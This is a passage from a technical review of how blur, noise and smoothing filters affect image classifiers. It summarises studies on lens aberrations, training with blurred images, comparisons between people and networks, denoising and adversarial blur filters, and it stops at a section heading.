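| Coma | 53.3% | 30.6% | 21.7% |
| Trefoil | 56.3% | 30.8% | 21.4% |

At severity 3, accuracy differs by at most 3.5 points across the five kernels. At severity 5, it is almost nine points higher under coma than under astigmatism, so at least that share of the images was classified correctly under coma but not under astigmatism. All five networks were also more accurate under coma and trefoil than under the disc at this severity. Either those two shapes preserve more of the information the networks use, or the kernels were less well matched in strength for the strongest blurs.

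Changes in the networks' ranking are better evidence for an effect of shape, because a mismatch in strength should help or harm all the networks together. At severity 3, MobileNet beat ResNeXt50 under the disc kernel (26.3% to 25.3%) but lost to it under coma (24.4% to 26.6%).

Müller and colleagues compared the rankings of all 70 networks with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The mean tau between the disc and the lens kernels was 0.276. Ignoring ties, about 64% of network pairs were therefore in the same order under both kernels, compared with 50% by chance. Tau counts a swap between two nearly equal networks as much as a swap between two very different ones, so it may exaggerate the practical difference. Even so, a network's rank under the standard defocus test is a poor predictor of its rank under another blur of similar strength.

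Training on lens blurs also helped least against the disc, which was not used in training. For DenseNet161 at severity 3, it raised accuracy by 28 to 30 points under each of the four lens blurs, but by 18 points under the disc.

### From single aberrations to real lenses

Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, repeated the ranking comparison with updated networks at severity 4. Among networks without special robustness training, tau between the disc ranking and the others was 0.36 for defocus with spherical aberration, 0.34 for astigmatism and 0.29 for trefoil. For coma it was 0.06, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Coma's kernel is lopsided, so it can shift waves as well as weaken them, but the experiment does not show whether this explains the low tau.

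Müller and colleagues also tested five networks on classes that differ only in detail. On Flowers-102 (102 species), mean accuracy fell from 95.5% on sharp images to 61.7% on OpticsBench. On Stanford Cars (196 kinds of car), it fell from 88.0% to 35.2%. Part of the gap between the datasets comes from differences in how the networks were trained.

Real lenses combine several aberrations, and their blur is usually milder than OpticsBench's. Müller and colleagues therefore traced light through 718 published lens designs and selected 100 that cover the full range of quality. They calculated each lens's kernel at five distances from the centre of the image and tested 12 networks on the 100-class dataset. Mean accuracy was 81.0% on sharp images, 67.8% with the real lenses and 48.3% on OpticsBench.

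Accuracy rose steadily with lens quality, measured by the frequency at which contrast falls to half. The correlation was 0.86. Strength therefore predicts most of the difference in average accuracy when blurs differ widely in strength, while shape matters more when their strengths are similar.

Which network did best still depended on the set of kernels. The largest vision transformer led on OpticsBench with 56.1%, ahead of the large ConvNeXt with 54.8%. With the real lenses, the ConvNeXt led with 73.8% to the transformer's 69.4%.

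### Motion blur designed to cause errors

An attacker can search for the kernel whose residual does the most damage, but the possible damage depends on which weights are allowed. If no weight is negative and the weights add up to one, each new pixel is a weighted mean, so its value stays between those of the darkest and brightest pixels in its window. If the same kernel also applies across the whole image, it can't amplify any spatial frequency. Negative weights remove both limits and allow a kernel to sharpen the image.

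Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, built attacks from weighted means. Their strongest version chooses a separate kernel for every pixel. The weights in each kernel add up to one, and the centre pixel must have the largest weight. The attack adjusts the weights by following the gradient of the network's error.

Using a separate kernel for each pixel can create fine patterns that a single smoothing kernel can't. For example, in a row of pixels with values 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, averaging the middle four alternately with their left and right neighbours, starting with the left, gives 15, 35, 35 and 55, so the even ramp becomes a series of uneven steps. Guo and colleagues found that this version of the attack produced noise-like distortions.

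The more natural version of the attack imitates movement. Software separates the main object from the background, and the attack chooses a direction and distance for each. All pixels in the object share one set of weights, and all pixels in the background share another. The table shows how often images made to fool Inception-v3 succeeded against it and against another network, Xception.

| Blur | Inception-v3 | Xception |
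|---|---|---|
| Disc | 30.0% | 18.8% |
| Gaussian | 34.7% | 26.1% |
| Adversarial motion | 65.6% | 33.5% |
| Separate kernel for each pixel | 89.2% | 71.2% |

These blurs differed in strength. Guo and colleagues set the disc's width, the Gaussian's sigma and the maximum number of weights in the attack all to 15, but a sigma of 15 produces a much wider blur than a 15-pixel disc. The motion attack could also move the object or background by up to 40% of the image's size. The table therefore shows that a search finds harmful blurs, but not how much of the harm comes from their shape.

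A further experiment used ordinary motion blur with equal weights. In a driving simulator, Guo and colleagues calculated a camera movement to fool Inception-v3 for each of 70 cars, moved the simulated camera along that path and averaged the pictures. The resulting blur fooled Inception-v3 in 85.3% of cases, but three other networks in only 10 to 15%.

### Learned filters with negative weights

Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, trained one small filter to cause errors on as many images as possible. The attack adds the filter's output to the original image:

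new image = image + (image filtered with k)

The weights in k can be negative and need not add up to one, so this isn't a pure smoothing filter. Training adjusts them to increase the network's error on its original labels, with a penalty on the sum of squared weights to limit the visible change. Applying the trained filter requires no further access to the network.

Warnecke and Rieck compared filters at the same level of distortion, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 25 brightness steps out of 255. The table gives flip rates on 5,000 test images after training on 3,000 others.

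| Network | 3×3 filter | 5×5 filter |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 80% | 94% |
| ResNet-50 | 51% | 68% |
| Inception-v3 | 31% | 48% |

They report that ordinary blur filters can't match these rates at the same distortion. On networks they had not been trained on, the 3×3 filters were 69% to 102% as successful as a filter trained for the target network. A filter with so few weights can encode little that is specific to one network.

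One of the ResNet-50 filters, scaled so that its largest weight has a size of 1, has a centre weight of −1.00, weights of about 0.80 directly above, below and beside the centre, and weights of about −0.53 in the corners. It resembles the Laplacian of Gaussian, a classic edge-finding filter with weights of −4, 2 and −1 in the same positions, but its centre is weaker relative to its other weights.

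The weights add up to about 0.1 in flat areas, where they nearly cancel, and to −6.3 on a single-pixel checkerboard. If the attack applies the filter at more than about a third of this scale, it reverses the checkerboard and increases its contrast, which no smoothing kernel can do.

The wrong labels also suggest that these filters add texture. When Warnecke and Rieck trained a 5×5 filter with weaker distortion for ResNet-50, 39% of the images whose predicted label changed were classified as "window screen", a fine mesh.

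## Training classifiers on blurred images

A classifier can fail on a blurred photograph because the blur removed the detail needed to tell the classes apart, or because the network never learned to use that detail even though enough of it remains. Training on blurred images with correct labels helps to distinguish these causes, since any accuracy the network regains must come from information that the blur preserved.

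### Defocus, camera shake and motion blur

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) tested VGG-16 on blurred ImageNet photographs. They scaled the photographs to 384 pixels on the shorter side, blurred them and then shrank them to 256 pixels for the network. They counted an answer as right if the correct class had one of the five highest scores. This measure, top-5 accuracy, can miss a change in the top label because the correct class may still be among the five.

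VGG-16 scored 90.9% on sharp images. Its accuracy fell to 81.5% under a disc-shaped defocus kernel with a radius of 4 pixels and to 61.0% at a radius of 8. Under Gaussian blur, it scored 62.4% at a sigma of 4 and 17.4% at a sigma of 8. Larger inputs reduced accuracy on blurred images further, since enlarging an image also widens its blur. At 512 pixels, accuracy on sharp images hardly changed, but accuracy at a defocus radius of 8 dropped to 22.5%.

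The team then fine-tuned the network, continuing its training from the existing weights for three passes through the training set. Each column of the table after the first two represents a different mix of training images. The camera-shake kernels follow random curved paths, and the team used separate sets of kernels for training and testing.

| Test images | Original network | Sharp + radius 4 | Sharp + radii 2, 4, 6, 8 | Radius 8 only | Sharp + camera shake |
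|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 91.4% | 90.6% | 16.1% | 90.6% |
| Disc, radius 4 | 81.5% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 67.0% | 87.8% |
| Disc, radius 8 | 61.0% | 66.9% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 82.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 73.2% | 80.8% | 60.5% | 88.8% |
| Horizontal motion, 8 pixels | 83.3% | 81.1% | 80.7% | 28.0% | 88.5% |

Training on a mix of sharp images and images blurred with all four disc sizes recovered 26 of the 30 points lost at radius 8 and lowered accuracy on sharp images by 0.3 points. Most of the loss therefore came from a lack of training on blurred images. Leaving out the sharp images gained another 1.4 points at radius 8 but left the network performing very poorly on everything else.

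The gain carried over unevenly to other blurs. Training on the four discs recovered about half of the accuracy lost under camera shake, and training on camera shake recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost at radius 8. But disc training lowered accuracy under horizontal motion by almost three points. Vasiljevic and colleagues point out that a disc weakens fine detail in every direction, while a straight motion blur weakens it in only one. Camera-shake kernels run in many directions, which may be why training on them helped with all the blurs in the table. Hendrycks and Dietterich read this study as showing that training on one blur does not carry over to others. That is true for discs and straight motion but too strong for discs and camera shake.

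Deblurring the images before classifying them worked no better than fine-tuning the network. On a subset of the test images blurred at radius 8, the original network reached 87.0% accuracy after deblurring with the exact kernel, about the same as the fine-tuned network's 87.2% on the blurred images. Deblurring took roughly four minutes per image.

Training recovered less of the lost performance when the network had to label every pixel, a task called segmentation. At radius 8, a standard score for the overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 70.0% to 23.1%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 43.0%. Blur destroys detail that is needed to find an object's exact boundary but usually not to name the object.

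### People and networks on the same pictures

People recognise blurred objects fairly well. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) had people and three ImageNet networks sort the same pictures, degraded in twelve ways, into 16 broad categories such as "dog" or "chair". People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, to limit how long they could process it. The blurs were Gaussian, with sigmas of up to 40 pixels on images 224 pixels wide. Five or six people took part in most of the experiments.

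People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. On blurred images, people were clearly more accurate than all three networks. People's answers also stayed spread over the 16 categories as the pictures got worse, while the networks increasingly gave the same few answers.

The results also show that low confidence is an unreliable warning of a bad picture for some networks. Vasiljevic and colleagues had suggested that a system could ask the user for another picture when confidence is low, because VGG-16's scores became much less decisive as blur increased. In the comparison with people, however, ResNet-152 became more certain again at the stronger blurs.

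Geirhos and colleagues next trained several ResNet-50 networks from scratch, each on one kind of degradation. Every network beat people by a large margin on the kind it was trained on, but rarely did better than an ordinary network on the others and sometimes did worse. The worst failure was between two types of noise that look much alike to people. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed near chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits, and vice versa.

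Training on more kinds of degradation did not solve the problem. Two more networks were trained on a mix of blur and every other degradation in the experiment except one of the two types of noise. They did well on everything in the mix but were right only 11 to 14% of the time on the noise left out. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on the missing noise scored above 70%.

### The texture account

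The gap between people and networks may arise because they use different cues. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by local texture, such as fur, while people use shape. Blur removes fine texture before overall shape, so it would remove the networks' main cue while preserving the one people use.

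To test the preference, the team used software that redraws one picture in the texture of another, producing images such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that matched the shape, among those that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

The team then restyled every image in the ImageNet training set to look like a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. If reliance on texture explains why networks classify blurred images poorly, this network should have classified them better.

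The network performed better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on nearly every other distortion but worse on blur. Its corruption error on ImageNet-C was 88.8 for defocus blur, compared with 74.7 for the ordinary ResNet-50, and 90.9 for zoom blur, compared with 79.9. Part of the difference reflects its lower accuracy on ordinary photographs (60.2% against 76.1%). But it also kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy under defocus blur, about 45% compared with 51%.

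Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network came to rely on sharp edges. Blur softens the outlines of shapes as well as texture, so a network can rely more on shape than on texture and still depend on fine detail. Ordinary networks rely on texture, but training them to use shape instead was not enough to make them robust to blur.

Training on paintings and ordinary photographs together worked better, lowering the corruption error to 69.6 for defocus blur and from 78.0 to 69.4 for motion blur. The error for zoom blur stayed about the same. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 74.6%.

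### Does training on blur produce a preference for shape?

Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, suspected that networks rely on fine texture because their training photographs are almost all sharp. Much of what people see, by contrast, is blurred, because human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze and the eye takes time to refocus.

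They trained eight convolutional designs from scratch on greyscale ImageNet pictures, with three different mixes for each design:

- Sharp images only.
- A weak-blur mix with 69% sharp images and most of the rest at a sigma of 1 pixel. The proportions came from eye-tracking measurements of how out of focus objects are just before people look at them in everyday tasks.
- A strong-blur mix with equal numbers of images at sigmas of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, to imitate the decline in sharpness away from the centre of gaze.

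The stripes that units responded to most strongly were coarser in networks trained on blurred images than in networks trained on sharp ones. Weak blur raised shape bias a little, and strong blur raised it to over 60%, still well below the human figure.

Blur training also significantly improved accuracy on 14 of 19 degradations from ImageNet-C and its extras. The strong mix helped with defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur, although the only blur in training was Gaussian. It also helped with pixel noise and JPEG compression, but not with fog, frost, snow or reduced contrast. Yin and colleagues' noise-trained networks had a similar weakness in fog.

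The improvement under motion blur contrasts with the small loss that Vasiljevic and colleagues found after training on disc-shaped blur. The two studies differ in kernel shape, range of blur strengths and whether training started from scratch, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

Jang and Tong's results conflict less than their paper suggests with the earlier claim that training on one distortion doesn't help with others. The noisy pictures in the earlier experiments had also lost 70% of their contrast, and blur training gave no protection against lost contrast. The earlier experiments also tested whether networks reached high accuracy on the new distortion, while Jang and Tong looked for any improvement.

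The researchers also tested whether training on blurred images makes networks more like biological vision. Using brain scans of people looking at pictures, they measured how similar the brain's responses to each pair of pictures were, did the same for a network's responses, and correlated the two sets of similarities. Blur-trained networks matched the scans better in early visual areas and, when all viewing conditions were combined, in later object-sensitive areas too. In recordings from macaque monkeys, blur-trained networks predicted the responses of single neurons better in the two earliest areas, V1 and V2, but no better in the later areas V4 and inferotemporal cortex.

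Blur-trained networks resembled early visual areas more closely in part because they were worse at telling some pictures apart. When only the fine detail remained, early visual areas responded similarly to different objects. The sharp-trained networks distinguished these pictures easily, while the blur-trained networks confused them more.

Across 17 recognition tests, including noise, rotation and filtering, blur training raised the networks' accuracy and made them agree with people more often, even in their mistakes. This is good evidence that sharp training photographs account for part of the gap between people and networks. Adversarial training also makes networks prefer coarser patterns, so blur may not be the only remedy.

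### Limits of the human likeness

In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) trained AlexNet on 16 broad categories, blurring a random half of the images with a sigma of 4. The network then tolerated blur about as well as people did in an online test, but its shape bias rose only slightly. When the network was trained on 1,000 classes, its shape bias hardly changed.

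The strength of the blur may explain much of the disagreement. A fifth of the images in Jang and Tong's strong mix were blurred with a sigma of 8, and their weak mix also had only a small effect on shape bias. Yoshihara and colleagues found no significant difference between using random sigmas from 0 to 4 and a fixed sigma of 4.

The researchers also covered alternate squares of a picture in grey. People can still use the overall arrangement of an object in such pictures, and their accuracy falls only a little. Blur training did not improve the network's accuracy on them, so a network can evidently learn to recognise blurred objects without learning to combine their parts.

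The order of training also matters. Babies see poorly at first, so some researchers suspect that early blur helps later vision develop. When Yoshihara and colleagues began with strongly blurred images and ended with sharp ones, the network kept almost none of its tolerance for blur. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* reports that Avberšek and colleagues likewise found that the benefit lasted only if blurred images stayed in the training set.

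A further experiment tested whether tolerance to blur carries over to categories that the network trained on only as sharp images. Training used sharp and blurred images of 15 categories but only sharp images of one other. The network then recognised 19% of blurred images from that category, against 78% for the others. When eight of the 16 categories were sharp only in training, accuracy on their blurred images was 5%, no better than guessing.

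These figures probably understate what the network learned about blur in general. In the second arrangement, every blurred training picture belonged to one of the other eight categories, so the network could learn to rule out the eight sharp-only categories whenever a picture was blurred. In practice, a network trained on a data set in which only some classes have blurred examples can learn to treat blur as a clue to the class.

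### How many blurred images are enough

Blurring a small share of the training images can be enough when the test images have the same blur. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and varied the share of blurred training images from 0 to 100%, with ten runs at each setting. They used Gaussian blurs with sigmas of 0.5, 1 and 2 pixels. A sigma of 2 is severe on a 32-pixel image, proportionally equivalent to 14 pixels on a 224-pixel photograph.

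When trained without blurred images, the network correctly classified about 20% of test images blurred with a sigma of 2. Blurring 10 to 20% of the training images raised this to above 80%. Accuracy on milder blurs reached about 90%, close to the network's 93% on clean images after ordinary training. Blurring 5% of the training images, or about 2,250 of 45,000, was enough to produce most of the gain.

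The loss of accuracy on clean images is harder to establish. The paper's summary describes the effect as minimal when 10% of the training images are degraded. According to the results section, training with sigmas of 1 and 2 made clean accuracy "drop around 20%", but the section does not give the share of training images that were blurred. Both statements can be true if the large drop occurred when all or nearly all the training images were blurred. This is plausible because VGG-16's accuracy on sharp images collapsed after it was trained only on images blurred with radius-8 discs.

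The experiment tested the easiest case, because the test images had the same type and strength of blur as the training images. In the VGG-16 experiment, training on images blurred with a disc of radius 4 recovered only a fifth of the accuracy lost at radius 8. If the strength of the blur isn't known in advance, the training images need to cover a range of strengths.

### Four filters in training for eye disease

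None of these experiments trained a network to label median-filtered or bilateral-filtered images correctly. *AdvBlur* (Kanagalingam, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2025) did use all four filters in training, but for a different purpose. Its classifier graded diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels, on a five-step scale from photographs of the eye. Such classifiers often do worse on photographs from unfamiliar cameras or hospitals because they have learned to rely on image features unrelated to the disease.

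The method adds heavily blurred copies of the photographs to the training set. Its median filter has a window of 151 pixels, large enough to erase the blood vessels and leave little but the background. Training pushes the network to be undecided about these copies, with a probability of 0.2 for each of the five grades. The penalty for a blurred copy is

penalty = (1/5) × Σ (p − 0.2)²

where p is the probability the network gives to each grade. An undecided network pays nothing. One that gives 0.6 to one grade and 0.1 to each of the others pays (0.4² + 4 × 0.1²) / 5, or 0.04. The aim is to stop the network from reading a grade out of the background. For the original photographs, training rewards the correct grade as usual.

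Kanagalingam and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with each filter in turn. They ran one test on photographs from two cameras not used in training and another on three outside datasets. The table gives average accuracy.

| Filter for the blurred copies | Two new cameras | Three outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 82.6% | 68.7% |
| Averaging | 78.1% | 56.6% |
| Bilateral | 77.7% | 57.1% |
| Gaussian | 77.3% | 56.6% |

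The median filter performed best on both cameras and on all three outside datasets, probably because it deletes thin lines and so erased the vessels more completely. If signs of disease survive in the blurred copy, the method trains the network to ignore them.

That advantage is specific to this method, which needs a filter that destroys the detail a network would need to recognise blurred objects. The test photographs were also unfiltered, so the table doesn't show which filter would change the most predicted labels.

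Even for this task, the comparison may depend on the filter settings. Kanagalingam and colleagues give the width of the median window but not the settings of the other three filters. A wide enough Gaussian or averaging kernel would also remove the vessels, as would a wide bilateral filter with a large range sigma.

There is also no run of the same network without blurred copies, so it is unclear whether the other three filters helped or harmed. The nearest figures come from an earlier study by Monedero and colleagues. Ordinary training on images from several cameras gave 75.2% on the two new cameras, slightly below the scores for all four filters. On the outside datasets, training with other image alterations gave 65.1%, well above the score for every filter except the median.

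## Filtering noisy and clean images before classification

Smoothing a noisy image removes some of the noise but also blurs the picture underneath. For an averaging or Gaussian filter F, a clean image x and added noise n, the result is

F(x + n) = x + F(n) + (F(x) − x)

F(n) is the noise left after filtering. F(x) − x is the change the filter makes to the clean image, which occurs even when there is no noise. Filtering brings the image closer to the clean original only if it reduces the noise by more than the distortion it adds.

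Suppose 3×3 averaging changes the pixels of a clean photograph by 10 brightness steps (root mean square). The filter also cuts the standard deviation of independent pixel noise to a third. The table shows the distance from the clean original before and after filtering.

| Noise | Distance before filtering | Distance after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 12.0 |
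| 40 | 40 | 16.7 |

The filter breaks even at a noise level of about 10.6. Below that, it does more harm than good by this measure.

The label also depends on the images used to train the classifier. If they were all sharp and clean, filtering a noisy image replaces noise with blur, which is also absent from the training images. Modern denoisers have the same problem. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) examined a denoiser based on a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators. The distance between the clean and denoised images grew with the noise, and a denoised image could be unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

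### Three filters on noisy digits

Tsybina and colleagues tested three smoothing filters on images fed to a small convolutional network, which had been trained on 7,500 unfiltered MNIST digits in pure black and white. They enlarged the test digits to 81×81 pixels and added noise. They then applied a 5×5 median, a 6×6 average or a bilateral filter with a spatial sigma of 2, and shrank the result to 28×28 pixels. At that size, the median and averaging windows would be about two pixels wide.

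The "salt and pepper" noise in this experiment inverts a random share of the pixels. Ordinary salt-and-pepper noise would leave about half of the chosen pixels in a black-and-white image unchanged, so a noise level of 0.15 here is as damaging as ordinary noise on 30% of the pixels.

Without a filter, the convolutional network's accuracy fell to chance, about 10%, at noise levels of 0.15 and above. With the bilateral filter, it performed about as well as with the paper's method, a simulated network of spiking neurons. That method kept accuracy above 80% up to a noise level of 0.3, where a vision transformer without a filter reached about 43%. On clean digits, the convolutional network scored above 96% with or without the bilateral filter, so any loss from filtering was less than four points.

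The three filters performed about equally, with the bilateral filter slightly ahead. By contrast, *Enhancing rice leaf images* (2025), which compared filters by image quality, found the median filter most effective against salt-and-pepper noise.

The settings may explain why the filters were so close on the digits. The bilateral filter probably acted almost like a Gaussian on these black-and-white images. Averaging and Gaussian smoothing turn noisy black and white areas into different greys, which the network can still tell apart. At a noise level of 0.3, black areas average 0.3 and white areas 0.7. The median restores pure black and white, with only about 2% of pixels wrong in flat areas at that noise level. All three filters therefore preserve the shape of a thick stroke.

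Training on noisy images also helped. After training on unfiltered digits with a noise level of 0.2, the network reached 88% accuracy on bilateral-filtered digits with a noise level of 0.35.

The second type of noise was occlusion, in which another digit covers part of the image. When the overlay was half the size of the image, the unfiltered network trained on digits of widely varying sizes scored 55%. The bilateral filter did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and the other two again performed similarly. Smoothing filters remove isolated pixels that differ from their neighbours, but the strokes of the second digit are as continuous as those of the first.

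Results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, followed the same pattern for both types of noise. Tsybina and colleagues converted these images to black and white too, so neither dataset tests how smoothing affects fine texture in a photograph.

### Restoring photographs for an existing classifier

Filtering can also help a classifier label noisy photographs correctly without retraining. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, added salt-and-pepper noise to 100 ImageNet photographs in steps of 5% until Google's image-labelling service returned completely different labels. This took 14.25% noise on average, and 35% was enough for every photograph.

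They then restored the images with a weighted average designed for this type of noise. They used an ordinary low-pass filter, which weakens fine detail, for images with Gaussian noise. The service returned mostly the same labels for all the restored images as for the originals. One photograph of a gazelle received the labels "ecosystem" and "leaf" with 10% noise, but regained "mammal" and "gazelle" after filtering.

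The restored gazelle picture differed from the original by only about 6 brightness steps (root mean square), whereas 10% salt-and-pepper noise causes a difference of about 40 on a mid-grey image. The filter therefore left little difference, but it had the advantage of being chosen for a known type of noise. Hosseini and colleagues also do not report how many labels returned.

A filter's strength must also suit the amount of noise. In *Convolutional Neural Network with Median Layers for Denoising Salt-and-Pepper Contaminations* (2019), one pass of a 5×5 median removed about half the noise from a heavily damaged image, and two passes removed about 90%. Denser noise needed more passes, but repeated filtering distorted the picture.

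### Images that look better but classify worse

In *Dirty Pixels*, Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues (2017) tested whether denoising designed for human viewers also helps a classifier. They measured the noise of a Nexus 5 phone camera and simulated it on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The classifier was Inception-v4, a convolutional network with 80.2% accuracy on the clean images.

They tried two established denoisers, non-local means and BM3D. Non-local means is similar to the bilateral filter but sets its weights by comparing small patches instead of single pixels. BM3D groups similar patches and denoises them together. The table gives accuracy in dim light at 3 lux and 6 lux, with more noise at 3 lux.

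| Treatment | 3 lux | 6 lux |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 63.6% |
| Non-local means | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| BM3D | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network fine-tuned on noisy images | 64.5% | 73.2% |
| Denoiser and network trained together | 69.6% | 74.8% |

At 3 lux, non-local means lowered accuracy by 13 points, and BM3D raised it by only 2. Fine-tuning the network on noisy images without denoising raised it by 19 points, so much of the useful detail was still present in the noisy images, but the original network could not use it.

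Training a denoiser together with the network gave the best results. This denoiser's output contained more noise than that of ordinary denoisers, but also more fine detail. It looked less sharp and scored worse on a standard measure of closeness to the original. Diamond and colleagues conclude from example images that denoising for human viewers removes detail needed for classification.

Some of the loss of accuracy may occur because the classifier was not trained on denoised images. Diamond and colleagues did not retrain Inception-v4 on images denoised with non-local means or BM3D, so their figures cannot separate this effect from that of lost detail.

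Denoising helped more in *On the Relation between Color Image Denoising and Classification* (2017), where it improved AlexNet's accuracy by 22.4% and VGG-16's by 10.7% under noise with a standard deviation of 50. It also turned some correct predictions into wrong ones. For example, AlexNet recognised a soup bowl in the noisy picture but not in the clean or denoised versions.

### Training and testing on the same kind of image

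One can measure the mismatch directly by training a separate classifier on each version of a dataset and testing every classifier on every version. *An empirical study on the effects of different types of noise* (Paranhos da Costa, Contato and colleagues, 2016) did this with clean images, images with three types of noise at five levels each, and noisy images restored with an 11×11 median filter or non-local means. The classifiers were linear and used hand-designed descriptions of texture and edges instead of a neural network.

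When the training and test images were treated the same way, classifiers did slightly better on denoised images than on noisy ones. They never did as well as on clean images, probably because the filters had removed detail and texture, which training on denoised images cannot restore. Classifiers trained on denoised images did poorly on noisy ones, which were unfamiliar to them.

Denoising can help a classifier even when it can train on the noisy images, because it learns from a limited number of examples. An ideal classifier would not benefit. The data processing inequality is a theorem stating that processing an image cannot add information about its class, and Turgeman and Tirer (2025) show in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that an ideal classifier therefore gains nothing from denoising.

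They prove this for a simplified problem with two classes. Each image is a list of d numbers, equal to its class mean plus Gaussian noise. The classifier estimates both means from N training images per class and assigns a new image to the nearer one. When d is large, its error rate is approximately

error ≈ Q(√S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)))

Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. S measures the separation between the classes as the squared distance from either class mean to the midpoint between them, divided by the noise variance. The preprocessing reduces d but leaves S unchanged, so it removes noise while preserving the difference between the classes.

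With S = 2.25 and 100 training images per class, reducing d from 2,000 to 1,000 cuts the error from about 26% to 20%. With 5,000 images per class, it cuts the error only from 7.5% to 7.1%. The ideal classifier's error is 6.7% for both values of d. However, blurring may reduce S, because the detail it removes may be what separates the classes.

Turgeman and Tirer also tested a neural denoiser on CIFAR-10 images with strong Gaussian noise, training one ResNet-18 on the noisy images and another on the denoised ones. Denoising reduced the error rate, and the relative gain first rose and then fell as the training set grew. They trained the denoiser on 15,000 extra clean images, but a version trained without clean images gave similar results.

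In *Performance Evaluation of Image Filtering for Classification and Retrieval*, Schubert and Mikolajczyk (2013) also filtered both the training and test images. They tried Gaussian blur, a bilateral filter, a more advanced edge-preserving filter and a colour correction on ordinary photographs from 20 classes. Their classifier used hand-designed descriptions of local edges.

For 16 of the 20 classes, the best of the four filters gave better results than no filter. The bilateral filter was best for ten classes, and Gaussian blur for only one. For birds, the bilateral filter raised average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks the right images first, from 37 to 43. Schubert and Mikolajczyk suggest that it removed distracting detail such as leaves while keeping the bird's outline. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the two researchers picked the best filter for each class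 after seeing the test results.

The median filter was tested only on finding matching logos, where its rank depended on how the software chose points to compare. With one method, the median filter raised the score by 3.0 points and the bilateral filter by 2.9. With the other, the median filter raised it by 5.8 points, Gaussian blur by 1.4 and the bilateral filter by 1.1.

### A median filter on clean datasets

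In *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024), Erukude, Joshi and Shamir applied OpenCV's 5×5 median filter to six datasets without added noise. They trained and tested one VGG-16 network on the original images and another on the filtered ones. The last two columns of the table come from Erukude's thesis, *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2024). They show accuracy when the networks were given only a 20×20-pixel corner of each image, which usually contained only background.

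| Dataset | Full image | Full image, median | Corner | Corner, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 59% | 55% | 17% | 13.9% |
| Natural Images | 85% | 81.6% | 27.6% | 23.5% |
| CT Scans (lungs) | 70% | 69% | 44% | 42% |
| COIL-20 (objects on a turntable) | 100% | 100% | 27.8% | 25% |
| Yale Faces | 70% | 70% | 17.7% | 17% |
| Caltech 20 (mixed sources) | 36.6% | 39% | 12.7% | 12.2% |

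Accuracy fell by three to four points on the two natural datasets and rose on the mixed one. It stayed about the same on the three datasets that the paper calls synthetic, which include real photographs taken under controlled conditions.

Erukude and colleagues attribute the difference to dataset bias. If someone takes all the images of one class in a single session, the lighting or the camera can leave a faint pattern that identifies the class. Corner accuracy on the original COIL-20 images was more than five times the 5% expected by chance, which is good evidence of such a pattern. Erukude and colleagues argue that median filtering removes real visual content but leaves the pattern in place or even reveals it, so they treat accuracy that holds up after filtering as a warning of bias.

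The corner results fit this explanation poorly. If the filter revealed the hidden signal, corner accuracy should have risen on the biased datasets, but it fell on all six. Most of the falls were small, though, so enough of the signal may have survived to classify the full images.

Simpler explanations are also possible. Objects on a plain background may be easy to recognise by their outlines, which a 5×5 median largely preserves, while natural photographs may require finer detail. COIL-20 was already at 100% and could not improve. Caltech 20's gain of 2.4 points may be due to chance differences between training runs, or the filter may have made a hard task easier to learn from few examples, as in Turgeman and Tirer's model. The fall on Natural Images is also uncertain, because with 709 test pictures, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

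Erukude and colleagues also report nearly identical results for larger windows, with accuracy falling only above 25×25 pixels. In the VeriVis tests, median windows of 3 to 9 pixels changed VGG-16's top label in 68% of trials. VGG-16 had been trained on unfiltered images, while Erukude and colleagues trained their networks on filtered ones, so the mismatch between training and test images probably explains part of the gap. The comparison is rough because VeriVis used only ten photographs and 1,000 possible classes, and counted label changes instead of measuring accuracy.

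## Median and bilateral filters against adversarial perturbations

Smoothing can restore a label that an adversarial perturbation has changed. Many perturbations are fine-grained, brightening one pixel and darkening the next, and these changes largely cancel when a filter mixes neighbouring pixels. But each filter cancels different patterns, and an attacker who knows the filter can choose a pattern that it doesn't remove.

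### Which patterns each filter removes

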